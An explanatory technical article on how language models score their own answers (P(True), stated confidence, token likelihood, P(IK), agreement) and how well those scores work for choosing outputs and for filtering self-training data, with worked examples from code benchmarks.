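# Language models' self-evaluation as a way to choose outputs and to filter training data

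## How a model can grade its own answers, and what the grade is used for

After a language model writes an answer, it can also produce a score for how likely that answer is to be correct. This score is called a self-evaluation signal, and it is useful mainly where there is no answer key. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) measures a common version, P(True), by showing a model its own proposed answer, asking whether it is true or false, and taking the probability the model gives to "True".

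One problem in the HumanEval benchmark is to write a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems, to test OpenAI's Codex models. Suppose a model writes four candidate programs for this problem and then scores each one. The scores here are illustrative.

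| Program | What it does | Score | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Finds the common elements as a set, then sorts them | 0.9 | Yes |
| B | Sorts the common elements, then turns them back into a set, which can lose the order | 0.8 | No |
| C | Loops through one list, collects each shared element once, sorts at the end | 0.6 | Yes |
| D | Sorts the shared elements but keeps repeats | 0.2 | No |

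A selector uses the scores when the model is run. It returns the top-scoring program, A, to the user, and A works. A training filter uses the scores to decide what the model learns from next. With a cut-off of 0.7, it keeps A and B, though B is wrong, and discards C, which works. Half of what the model now learns from is wrong. The same scores may therefore be good enough for choosing an answer but not for choosing training data.

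Sometimes the same grade can be used for both purposes. In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) had models check their own solutions in three stages. The model reconstructed the question from the solution and compared it with the original, then checked the facts and logic, then checked correctness. Each stage ran five times, and a solution passed only if every verdict was favourable. On the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, the open model Qwen3-4B scored 59.3% unaided, 68.0% when this check chose among its answers, and 69.3% after training on answers to other questions that had passed the check. Choosing at run time took up to 168 model calls per problem, compared with one for the retrained model. The larger Qwen3-8B did better with choosing (67.7%) than with training (64.7%), so neither use was consistently better. These results also come from mathematics and an unusually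 strict check.

### Sampling programs and counting successes

A language model writes a program one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. This random selection, called sampling, is why the same prompt can produce different programs. Multiplying the probabilities of all the drawn tokens gives the probability of the whole program, which can serve as the model's grade for it.

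Temperature, T, controls how often the model samples less likely tokens. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. Two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.94 and 0.06 at T = 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.33 at T = 2. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* that no single temperature suits a whole program. After "if n ==" there is usually one sensible continuation, so a low temperature is safer. At the start of a function body, a loop or a recursive call might both lead to working code, so the variety from a higher temperature helps.

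A unit test runs a program on one input and compares the output with the expected one. HumanEval has 7.7 tests per problem on average. In benchmarks of this kind, the tests are hidden from the model, and a program counts as correct if it passes them all.

The basic measure of success, pass@1, is the share of problems that a single sampled program solves. The related pass@k is the share for which at least one of k samples passes. Estimating it from exactly k samples is noisy, so Chen and colleagues drew n = 200 programs per problem, counted the number c that passed, and worked out the chance that a random batch of k would include at least one of those:

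pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over problems,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For the four programs in the table, n = 4 and c = 2, which gives 0.5 for k = 1 and 1 − 1/6 = 0.83 for k = 2.

More samples help most on hard problems. In examples from Chen and colleagues, a single program from their 12-billion-parameter model passes 90% of the time when the task is to add one to every element of a list, but only 0.5% of the time when it is to decode a string with cyclically shifted letters. At the lower rate, 100 independent samples include a working program about 39% of the time. Variety matters more as the number of samples grows, and the best temperature rises too. For one smaller Codex model, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100.

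Best-of-n samples n candidates for a problem, scores each, and returns the one with the highest score. Picking at random achieves pass@1, and no selector can beat pass@n, because it can't return a correct program the model never wrote. Chen and colleagues measured how much of this gap a model's own probabilities could close. A single sample from Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on correct standalone functions, solved 37.7% of HumanEval. Picking the program with the highest average log-probability per token out of 100 samples solved 44.5%, and picking with the unit tests themselves solved 77.5%. The model's own score therefore gained about 7 of the 40 possible percentage points. With the 12-billion-parameter Codex, using the sum of the log-probabilities instead of the average could do slightly worse than picking at random.

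Newer models start from a much higher accuracy, and the range is narrower. In *Primal Generation, Dual Judgment* (Jiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-30B-Thinking wrote four programs per problem and ranked them itself. On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming-contest problems, its pass@1 was 65.4% and its best-of-4 accuracy was 68.7%.

### Turning scores into training data

Supervised fine-tuning continues a model's training on problems paired with answers. For each token of an answer, the procedure adjusts the model so that this token becomes more probable given the problem and the tokens before it. In symbols, it minimises the average over the training pairs (x, y) of

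−Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎),

where x is the problem and yₜ is the t-th token of the answer. The answers can be the model's own samples. Nothing in the formula refers to correctness, so if programs A and B both enter the training set, the procedure reinforces the bug in B just as it reinforces the working code in A. Only the filter keeps B out. In the words of *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026), a study of repeated self-training on code, "the acceptance filter defines the next training distribution".

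A model can improve by training on its own answers even without a correctness filter. Zhang and colleagues took about 10,000 contest problems, sampled one program for each, removed only empty answers and one-line stubs, and fine-tuned on the rest. Pass@1 on LiveCodeBench rose from 42.4% to 55.3% for Qwen3-30B-Instruct. They attribute the gain to their temperature and truncation settings, which cut off improbable tokens during sampling. In their account, training on such samples teaches the model to avoid stray tokens where only one continuation works. Lee and Liang saw the opposite with Qwen3-4B, which got worse at code after training on its unfiltered programs and better after training on programs that had passed its own check. The two experiments differ in models, prompts and sampling settings, any of which might account for the disagreement. Because unfiltered training can also help, a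 gain over the original model is weak evidence that a filter picked out correct programs. Isolating the filter's effect requires a comparison with the same training on unfiltered samples.

Preference training takes a better and a worse answer to the same problem and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. The usual method for this training is direct preference optimisation. The scores in the table could supply one such pair, "A over D". *Self-Improving Code Generation via Semantic Entropy and Behavioral Consensus* (Zhang, Cheng and Hu, 2026) builds its pairs by running a model's programs on shared inputs and checking which ones behave alike. It gives a pair less weight in training when few other programs behave like the preferred one.

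In reinforcement learning, the model samples new answers throughout training, a reward function scores each one, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward can come from unit tests or from the model's own judgement.

### Measuring whether a score is any good

AUROC is the probability that a randomly drawn correct answer scores higher than a randomly drawn wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the table, the correct programs score 0.9 and 0.6, and the wrong ones score 0.8 and 0.2. The correct program scores higher in three of the four correct–wrong pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Halving every score would not change the AUROC, because it depends only on their order.

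A model is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often its answers are right, so about 70% of the answers it scores 0.7 should be correct. *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (Spiess, Gros and colleagues, 2024) examined thousands of single-line code completions and found that only 52% of those with an average token probability above 90% passed the tests.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. It groups answers into bins by score, then averages the gap between each bin's average score and its share of correct answers, weighting each bin by its size. If ten programs score 0.8 and six of them work, and another ten score 0.3 and three work, the gaps are 0.2 and 0, so the ECE is 0.1.

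The Brier score is the average squared difference between the model's score for each answer and the outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and a model that scores every answer 0.5 gets 0.25. For the four programs, the Brier score is (0.01 + 0.64 + 0.16 + 0.04) / 4 ≈ 0.21. About three quarters of that comes from program B, which the model scored 0.8 even though it was wrong.

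A score can have a low ECE and still be useless. In an example from Spiess and colleagues, GPT-3.5 solved about 72% of the problems in a set of basic Python exercises. Giving every program a score of 0.72 would produce an ECE of zero. The AUROC would be 0.5, so the score could not help choose between two programs, and any cut-off would accept either everything or nothing. The Brier score would be 0.72 × 0.28 ≈ 0.20, a baseline that a useful score has to beat. Kadavath and colleagues sometimes found a trade-off between good ordering and good calibration, which is one reason to report more than one measure. *Functional Entropy* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) reports several across five models and 1,711 problems, with AUROC as the main measure and ECE and the Brier score for calibration.

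### Why code, and what the tests miss

To compute any of these measures, a researcher must know which answers were correct. Judging an essay takes a human reader, and even then readers disagree. Programs can be run, so a researcher can check thousands of self-judgements automatically. Running them also works when two programs do the same thing but share hardly a line, as A and C do. Comparing their text with a reference solution would be misleading in that case.

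People who use these models often have no such tests. Chen and colleagues give the example of autocomplete, which should show one suggestion even though nobody has written tests for it. Automatically generated tests are a partial substitute, but Bouchard and colleagues warn that they may miss important failures. Researchers studying self-evaluation therefore usually withhold tests from the model while it scores its programs, then use them to check the scores.

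A program can pass its tests and still be incorrect. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) reports that ChatGPT wrote Program B, which passed every HumanEval test for the task but fails when both lists are [6, 8, 1]. With about 80 times as many tests, the pass@k of the models in the study fell by up to 19.3–28.9%, depending on k.

Larger test suites accept fewer buggy programs, but they still accept some. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) had AI coding agents write tests designed to break programs submitted to AtCoder, a programming-contest site. One agent's tests exposed bugs in 589 of the 20,375 programs that the site had accepted (2.9%), and using five agents raised the count to at least 906. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) examined 216 repaired programs that had passed LiveCodeBench's tests but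 differed from the reference solution. Four of them failed the full hidden tests at LeetCode, another contest site.

Work on real software is harder to test. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 reported issues from open-source projects, each with tests for the fix. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened those tests and examined 100 AI-written fixes that had passed the old tests but failed the new ones. Of these, 47% contained logic errors and 35% were incomplete. However, for 53 of the 500 issues, the new tests were too strict because they required details specific to the reference fix.

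That opposite error, rejecting correct code, can be common. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) audited 138 problems that one of the company's models did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of them. One set of tests imported a function by a name that the description never mentioned, so valid fixes that didn't use that name failed. Because the audited problems were already suspected of being faulty, the figure is weak evidence about the rest of the benchmark. Tests can also be flaky, passing or failing depending on network conditions or the order in which they run. Spiess and colleagues found that 6.89% of completions that exactly matched the original project's line still failed.

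Because of these errors, the original HumanEval tests would count a model's low score for program B as a mistake, even though the score is right. An error rate of two or three percent hardly matters when comparing a signal with an AUROC of 0.6 to one with an AUROC of 0.85. It matters much more for a training filter whose accepted programs pass the tests 97% of the time, because the tests could miss as many bugs in those programs as they catch.

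## The signals: asked-for probability, stated confidence and token likelihood

The scores in the four-program table, from 0.9 down to 0.2, could have been calculated in several ways. A researcher can ask the model whether a program is correct and take the probability it assigns to "True", have the model write down a percentage, or use only the probabilities of the program's tokens. The choice affects how well the scores separate correct programs from incorrect ones. When Spiess and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write HumanEval programs, the true-or-false question gave an AUROC of 0.74, while the written percentage gave 0.54, barely better than guessing.

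### P(True)

P(True) always concerns one finished answer. In Kadavath and colleagues' format, the prompt labels the problem "Question" and the answer "Proposed Answer", then ends with "Is the proposed answer: (A) True (B) False The proposed answer is:". The score comes from comparing the model's next-token probabilities for "(A)" and "(B)", so the model does not have to write anything.

Many later versions ask for the word itself. That complicates the calculation, because a model's vocabulary holds several spellings of "True" and "False". Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, sets out the steps:

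1. Run the model on the prompt up to the point where the verdict should come, and take the logit of every token in the vocabulary. A logit is the raw score that the software converts into a probability.
2. Collect the tokens that spell "True", including versions in capitals or with a leading space. Do the same for "False".
3. In each group, add up the exponentials of the logits and take the logarithm of the sum. Call the two results ℓ_T and ℓ_F.
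4. Compute P(True) = 1 / (1 + exp(ℓ_F − ℓ_T)).

The last step is a renormalisation. If m_T is the total probability of the "True" tokens and m_F the total for "False", the formula is the same as

P(True) = m_T / (m_T + m_F).

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.50 to "True" and 0.10 to " True", with a leading space. It assigns 0.15 and 0.05 to the same two spellings of "False", and the remaining 0.20 to other tokens, such as "The" or a line break. Then m_T is 0.60, m_F is 0.20, and P(True) is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. Using only the probability of "True" without the space would have given 0.50.

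Without renormalisation, a low score can mean either that the model favoured "False" or that it was likely to write something else. Spiess and colleagues computed the score both ways for GPT-3.5 on HumanEval. Renormalising cut the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.19 and hardly changed the AUROC (0.73 to 0.74). For CodeGen2, an older model that solved only 23% of the problems, renormalising raised the error from 0.24 to 0.45. The raw scores may have been low because the model gave probability to other tokens, and so happened to be close to its low accuracy. Bouchard and colleagues define P(True) as the probability of "True" without renormalisation, so figures from different papers can refer to slightly different quantities.

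"Normalised" has a second meaning in this literature. According to *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026), models tend to affirm any answer a prompt presents, which inflates P(True) for both right and wrong answers. The method therefore also computes P(True) for several alternative answers, then divides the original answer's P(True) by the total for all the answers. The result depends on which alternatives the researcher supplies. Renormalising over "True" and "False" needs no alternatives but does not correct this bias.

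The wording of the question can change the score as well. Phalod compared a plain verification prompt with one that presented the task as an audit. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the audit prompt raised the AUROC from 0.548 to 0.620 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, it rose only from 0.765 to 0.770.

### The original experiments

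Kadavath and colleagues introduced the name P(True), but *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) had used the idea two months earlier, under the name "indirect logit". It appended a true-or-false line to GPT-3's answers to arithmetic questions and used the log-probability of "True". Kadavath and colleagues tested the approach on more kinds of task and across a range of model sizes.

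The experiments used four models, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. The models were trained to predict text, about 10% of it code, and had no further training on Python. Each model answered questions from five sets at temperature 1: TriviaQA (trivia), Lambada (filling in a missing word in a passage), arithmetic, GSM8k (school mathematics problems with written working) and HumanEval (Python programming problems). It then scored its own answers.

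In the zero-shot setting, where the prompt had no examples from the task at hand, typical answers got a P(True) close to 50%, and calibration was poor. The 52-billion-parameter model's scores still clearly separated correct from wrong answers. The setting was only loosely zero-shot, because the fixed prompt included six worked examples of trivia, arithmetic and gap-filling questions, which were the first ones the researchers tried.

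Calibration became reasonably good when the prompt contained 20 examples from the same task, each with the right verdict. The examples improved calibration more than AUROC. This version of P(True) still needs a small answer key, because someone has to know the right verdict for each example. Kadavath and colleagues took their examples from the test set itself. For a new programming task, a developer would first have to test 20 programs.

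Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were correct much more often than answers in general, and the difference grew with model size. But on HumanEval and GSM8k, the fixed prompt seemed to work better than the 20 examples for picking out correct answers. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that answer length may be the reason.

For a second improvement, the researchers sampled five answers to a question, listed them all in the prompt, and then asked the model about one of them. This helped considerably on the short-answer tasks but, again, much less on HumanEval and GSM8k, where answers are longer. A likely reason is that a repeated trivia answer is easy to spot in a list, while five programs that do the same thing may look quite different.

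The experiments also had models of different sizes judge each other's answers. Larger models judged better, and smaller models' answers were easier for judges of every size to classify. A model's own answers are harder for it to judge, perhaps because they lie close to its boundary between plausible and implausible answers. A model's AUROC from judging a weaker model's programs will therefore tend to overstate how well it can judge its own.

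Most models in use today have been trained further after pretraining, which can distort their probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested versions of their models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Calibration looked very poor, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely repaired it on three evaluations. They caution that heavier training might cause damage that this adjustment cannot fix.

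### Stated confidence

Stated confidence, also called verbalised confidence, is a number or phrase that the model writes as ordinary text. The prompt might ask for a probability between 0 and 1 that the program will pass all its tests. The software then has to extract the number from the output and handle outputs that don't contain one. In *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026) ask for a line of the form "Confidence: c", take the last number that fits the pattern, and clip it to the range 0 to 1. Under this rule, a confidence of 95 written as a percentage is scored as 1 instead of 0.95.

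Spiess and colleagues sampled the statement at temperature 1. If no probability appeared, they tried up to three more times, and if there was still none, they recorded 0.5. On average, 4% of GPT-3.5's scores and 14% of Codex's were exactly 0.5, so the default accounts for at most those shares.

Software reads P(True) directly from the model as a probability, so it can take almost any value, and repeating the calculation gives the same result. Stated confidence is a sampled answer, so it can change from one run to the next. It also tends to be coarse. Bouchard and colleagues offered six levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". With so few levels, several candidates for one problem can easily tie for first place, and the selector then needs another way to choose among them.

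Stated confidence can be combined with token probabilities. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* divides the confidence scale into ten bins, each labelled with a single digit, and averages the bins weighted by the probability the model assigns to each digit, instead of using only the digit it writes. This gives a finer score but requires access to token probabilities, which some commercial models do not provide. For those models, stated confidence may be the only direct self-judgement available.

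### Token likelihood

The remaining scores need no question about correctness. With p₁ to pₙ for the probabilities of a program's n tokens, the common ways of combining them are:

| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Average token probability | (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n |
| Sequence probability | p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ |
| Length-normalised sequence probability | (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n) |
| Minimum token probability | the smallest of p₁, …, pₙ |

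Sequence probability falls as programs get longer. If every token has a probability of 0.99, a program of 50 tokens has a probability of 0.61 and one of 200 tokens has a probability of 0.13. Taking the n-th root, where n is the number of tokens, gives 0.99 for both. Chen and colleagues ranked Codex's programs by average log-probability, which is the logarithm of this length-normalised probability, so the two measures always rank candidates in the same order.

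Length is a particular problem when comparing different tasks. Kadavath and colleagues avoided the unnormalised sum of token log-probabilities because harder HumanEval problems need longer programs, so the sum would partly measure length. But normalising doesn't always help. In Spiess and colleagues' HumanEval results, sequence probability had a higher AUROC than average token probability for GPT-3.5 (0.77 versus 0.61) but a lower one for CodeGen2 (0.44 versus 0.67).

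All of these scores measure how expected a piece of text is, which is only indirectly related to whether it is correct. Programs A and C in the table both work, but the one written in the more common style will usually be more probable. A common mistake can be probable too. In *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had Google's PaLM 2 sample four answers to each TruthfulQA question, used each score to pick one, and measured how well the score separated correct picks from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.40 for sequence likelihood, which is worse than guessing, and 0.50 for the length-normalised form. It was 0.74 for the renormalised probability of "Yes" when the model was asked whether the answer was correct. With GPT-3, the same method gave only 0.48.

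Whether asking the model works better than using likelihood can also depend on how likelihood is scored. Phalod had Qwen2.5-7B choose among the listed answers to multiple-choice questions, and converted the likelihoods of the options into probabilities that summed to one. On ARC-Challenge, P(True) had a higher AUROC (0.886) than both the length-normalised score (0.555) and the summed score (0.753). On TruthfulQA, its AUROC of 0.667 was higher than that of the length-normalised score (0.593) but lower than that of the summed score (0.742). The comparison with the summed score is not exact, because the answer selected by that score sometimes differed from the one evaluated with P(True). The answers were also short, and length causes fewer problems in short answers than in programs.

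### P(IK): predicting success before there is an answer

P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability a model gives, before writing an answer, that it will answer a question correctly. Kadavath and colleagues define the true value as the share of the model's answers that are correct when sampled at temperature 1. For a programming problem, this is the model's pass@1.

The researchers had to train their models to produce this number. For each question, they sampled 30 answers and checked them. If 20 were correct, they put 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know" in the training data. They then added an extra output to the model, called a value head, and fine-tuned the whole model to predict the label from the question alone. An early attempt to have the model state its confidence in words brought no major gains.

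P(IK) gives one number per problem, so a selector cannot use it to choose which of four programs to return. It could still help with training data, for example as a way to set aside problems that the model is unlikely to solve. P(True) gives a separate number for each program, so it can be used for either purpose.

Kadavath and colleagues tested whether P(IK) carries over to new tasks, using Python functions from GitHub. A 52-billion-parameter model trained for P(IK) only on trivia reached an AUROC of 0.687 at separating functions it would usually get right from the others. After training on every task except GSM8k, it reached 0.881. Only the lower figure measures transfer from trivia to code, because the larger training set included other Python functions. The labels for those functions came from running tests, so the higher figure also depends on an external check.

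It is less clear how much P(IK) reflects what a particular model knows, since a score that tracked only how hard questions are for models in general would still do well. Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models with different training data, using trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. The first model's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions that only it got right and 0.408 on those that only the other got right. For the second model, the averages were 0.477 and 0.409. P(IK) therefore reflected some information specific to each model, but the differences were only six or seven percentage points.

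The score responds to information in the prompt. For the question "Which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?", P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when the prompt included the relevant Wikipedia article before the question.

### Agreement among samples

A different approach is to sample several answers to the same problem and count how many agree. An answer's agreement score is the fraction of the other samples that match it. The model doesn't have to judge whether any answer is correct, so agreement is a separate signal from P(True) and P(IK), although all three can be high for the same easy problem.

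Software can compare trivia answers as text and programs by what they do on the same inputs. A model can also judge whether two programs behave alike, as in the functional entropy method of Bouchard and colleagues, without judging whether either is correct.

Kadavath and colleagues showed that variation in the text of a model's answers is a poor guide to whether it can write correct code. They sampled 200 answers to each question and calculated their entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many different texts. Low entropy was a useful sign that a model knew the answer to a trivia question. On HumanEval, a set of coding problems, it became less useful as models grew, because larger models often wrote a variety of correct programs.

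The main weakness of agreement as a signal is that it favors mistakes the model makes consistently. If nine programs out of ten contain the same bug, those nine agree with each other and the correct one looks like the exception. The prompt that lists five samples before asking for P(True) combines agreement with self-evaluation, since the model can see which answers recur, so a high score may partly reflect repetition.

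There is also a confusing use of the name. Rakasi and colleagues, who studied whether models can correct their own code, apply the term "P(True)" to a pass rate. They sample K programs, run each against the tests, and compute

(number of programs that pass) / K.

This calculation estimates the true value of P(IK) with an external verifier. The paper reports correlations with correctness of 0.842, 0.782 and 0.303 for three small models, and suggests that the lowest figure reflects less consistent self-evaluation. But no model evaluated itself in this calculation. The tests supplied both the score and the definition of correctness, so the high correlations are not evidence that models can judge their own code.

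### One wrong comparison operator

A hard case for these signals is a program that looks ordinary but has one wrong symbol. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (Gros and Devanbu, 2025) gives a real example, GPT-4o's solution to a HumanEval task. The task is to rotate the digits of a number to the right by a given shift, but to return the digits reversed if the shift is greater than the number of digits. The program's only error is on its third line, where it uses ">=" instead of ">" and so also reverses the digits when the shift equals their number. For 12 and a shift of 2, it returns 21 instead of 12.

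Small errors like this are typical of easier tasks. Under a stricter set of tests, GPT-4o failed 25 of the 164 HumanEval problems. Stronger models repaired 22 of those programs by changing 7.5 tokens on average. On LiveCodeBench, the average repair changed 97 tokens, close to half of the program, so failures on contest problems usually involve more than one wrong operator.

The table shows the likelihood scores for such a case, calculated from illustrative token probabilities. All three programs have 60 tokens. In the two wrong programs, every token except the operator has a probability of 0.99. In the correct one, ten tokens have a probability of 0.70, because other variable names or another kind of loop would have worked equally well, and the rest have 0.99.

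| Program | Average | Sequence | Length-normalised | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong operator, probability 0.55 | 0.983 | 0.304 | 0.980 | 0.55 |
| Wrong operator, probability 0.97 | 0.990 | 0.536 | 0.990 | 0.97 |
| Correct, with ten open choices | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.934 | 0.70 |

The average, sequence and length-normalised scores all rank both wrong programs above the correct one. The minimum reveals the error only in the first row, where the model gave the operator a low probability. If that probability is high, as in the second row, no combination of these probabilities will reveal the bug. Faulty lines do get high probabilities in practice. Spiess and colleagues describe one, a filter built around a "!=" comparison, to which GPT-3.5 gave an average token probability of 91%.

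P(True) and stated confidence let the model assess the whole program after writing it. But a model that misread "greater than" while writing may misread it again while checking. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (2026) describes a way to test for this. The researchers take programs that a contest site has accepted and insert one defect into each. They rank a switch between "<=" and "<" as the hardest of their four defects to notice. For comparison, they make a similar edit that leaves the program's behaviour unchanged, since a judge might lower its score after any edit. The main analysis counts only cases where the judge had rated the original program at 0.5 or higher.

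Models make mistakes of this kind even when they can see both versions. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) had models decide whether a small edit changed what a program does. In 33 of the wrong decisions, the edit swapped one comparison operator for another that accepts some of the same values, as ">" and ">=" do. Only four involved an operator that pointed the opposite way. These are counts, not error rates, so the first kind of edit may have been more common. A P(True) prompt is harder in one respect, because the model sees only the faulty program and has to compare it with a description in words.

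## Ranking within one problem and accepting across many

Whichever method produces the scores, a selector compares programs written for the same problem. A training filter that applies one cut-off score to every problem also has to score programs consistently across problems.

Suppose a model writes four programs for each of three problems and scores them as follows. The scores are illustrative.

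| Problem | Scores of correct programs | Scores of wrong programs |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95, 0.93, 0.88 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.45, 0.40, 0.35 |
| C | none | 0.85, 0.82, 0.80, 0.78 |

A selector returns the top-scoring program for each problem, and this solves A and B. It fails on C because none of the programs for C works, so two out of three is the best possible result. Picking at random would succeed 75% of the time on A, 25% on B and never on C, which averages one problem in three.

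A filter with a cut-off of 0.75 accepts eight programs, all four for A and all four for C. Only three of them are correct, so the purity of the accepted set (the share that is correct) is 37.5%, compared with 33% if the filter had accepted all twelve programs. The filter also discards the only working program for B. Moving the cut-off doesn't fix this. At 0.60, the filter keeps B's working program but still accepts everything for C. At 0.92, it accepts only two programs, both correct and both for A.

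### Order and scale

A selector uses only the order of the scores within each problem. Let s(x, y) be the score of program y on problem x, so that the selector returns the y with the largest s(x, y). If we replace every score with gₓ(s(x, y)), where gₓ is an increasing function that can differ from one problem to the next, the programs for each problem stay in the same order and the selector's choice doesn't change.

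For example, if we multiply B's scores by 1.5 and halve C's, the order within each problem does not change, so the selector returns the same three programs. But the filter at 0.75 now accepts the four programs for A and the one working program for B, whose score has risen to 0.90. Purity rises from 37.5% to 80%.

A filter accepts the same outputs if one increasing function is applied to every score, as long as the developer moves the cut-off to match. This may no longer hold if the function differs between problems, so a score of 0.8 has to indicate the same chance of being correct on an easy problem as on a hard one.

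If the scores are also calibrated, the developer can predict the purity without an answer key by averaging the scores of the accepted programs. A cut-off of 0.75 then gives an expected purity of at least 75%. In the example, however, the eight accepted programs have an average score of 0.86, more than twice their actual purity. A cut-off that works on one kind of task may also fail on another. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied models that filter their own answers. The best cut-off for a given way of scoring was similar for most of the models, but the researchers caution against expecting it to carry over to different tasks.

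Some selectors depend on the size of the scores. A weighted vote adds up the scores of all the samples that reach the same answer and returns the answer with the highest total. In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) weighted ten samples by P(True) and matched the accuracy of a plain majority vote over 14.8 samples. When they rescaled the scores within each question before voting, to adjust how strongly differences counted, the ten samples matched a plain vote over 18.6. The rescaling would not have helped best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores.

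### A score that can filter but not choose

The same example shows that a score can help a filter without helping a selector. Suppose each program's score is the pass rate of its problem, which is what P(IK) is meant to predict. The programs for A all get 0.75, those for B get 0.25 and those for C get 0. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 accepts only the four programs for A, three of which are correct, so purity is 75%. But the four programs for each problem are tied, so the selector can only pick at random, which solves one problem in three on average.

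These scores are perfectly calibrated, since exactly 75% of the programs scored 0.75 are correct, and likewise for the other two values. Like the constant score of 0.72 for GPT-3.5's programs, they can't help choose between two programs for the same problem.

Taubenfeld and colleagues found that the best-calibrated of several confidence signals improved weighted voting the least. They compared the signals across nine models and four benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning, measuring calibration and within-question discrimination, which is how often a correct answer scores higher than an incorrect answer to the same question. A stated yes-or-no confidence had the lowest calibration error, 0.005, but its discrimination was only 52.2%. P(True) improved the vote most, with a calibration error of 0.030 and a discrimination of 62.3%.

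### Why a pooled AUROC can mislead

AUROC measures order, but researchers usually compute it over programs for many problems at once, so most of the correct–wrong pairs come from different problems. A selector never has to compare such pairs. In the example, only six of the 32 correct–wrong pairs pair programs for the same problem.

| | Original scores | Pass rates as scores |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC over all pairs | 0.81 | 0.88 |
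| AUROC, same-problem pairs | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| AUROC, different-problem pairs | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Problems the selector solves | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 on average |
| Purity of the filter | 37.5% (cut-off 0.75) | 75% (cut-off 0.5) |

The pass rates have the higher pooled AUROC, yet they are useless for choosing. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the relationship as

pooled AUROC = λ × within-problem AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-problem AUROC,

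where λ is the share of correct–wrong pairs that come from the same problem. Here λ is 6/32, or 0.19. It shrinks quickly as a benchmark grows. With m problems that all have the same mix of correct and wrong programs, λ is 1/m, so for 500 problems it would be 0.2%. Within-problem ranking could then go from perfect to random and lower the pooled figure by only 0.001.

If each problem has only one scored answer, λ is zero, and the pooled AUROC doesn't measure how well a method chooses between candidates. In their functional entropy study, Bouchard and colleagues drew ten extra programs per problem to measure agreement, but scored only one program per problem. Their measure of agreement in behaviour reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.87 on LiveCodeBench, depending on the model. This supports using the measure to filter across problems, but doesn't show whether it could pick the best of several programs.

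Bulut shows that pooled and within-problem AUROC can differ widely. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, used the activations four tokens into each answer to a mathematics problem to predict whether the answer would be correct. Its pooled AUROC was 0.849. On the 22 problems with enough correct and wrong answers to compare, its average within-problem AUROC was 0.496, no better than guessing. The probe had apparently learned to recognise hard problems.

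Coding agents, which work on a task over many steps, show the same effect. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, describe two tasks from the Django web framework. An agent solved one in nine of ten runs and the other in one of ten. Scoring every run by its task's failure rate predicts failure with an AUROC of 0.900 when the two tasks are pooled, but exactly 0.500 within each task. Pooled AUROC compares failed runs with successful ones, and in their collections of repeated runs, more than 99.93% of these pairs came from different tasks or different models.

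The gap can be smaller. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) examined a language model that scores proposed fixes for SWE-bench Verified issues without running them. Its AUROC was 0.79 when fixes for all issues were pooled and 0.75 within an issue. Pooling only slightly overstated how well the score could choose among fixes for the same issue, even though the agent tended to solve issues with higher average scores more often (a correlation of 0.59).

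Token probabilities seem to carry more information about the problem than about the particular answer. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested four scores based on token probabilities on five reasoning models, using mathematics and science questions. For every model, each score ranked questions by difficulty better than it ranked answers to the same question. For GPT-OSS-20B, all four scores ranked answers to the same question at close to chance.

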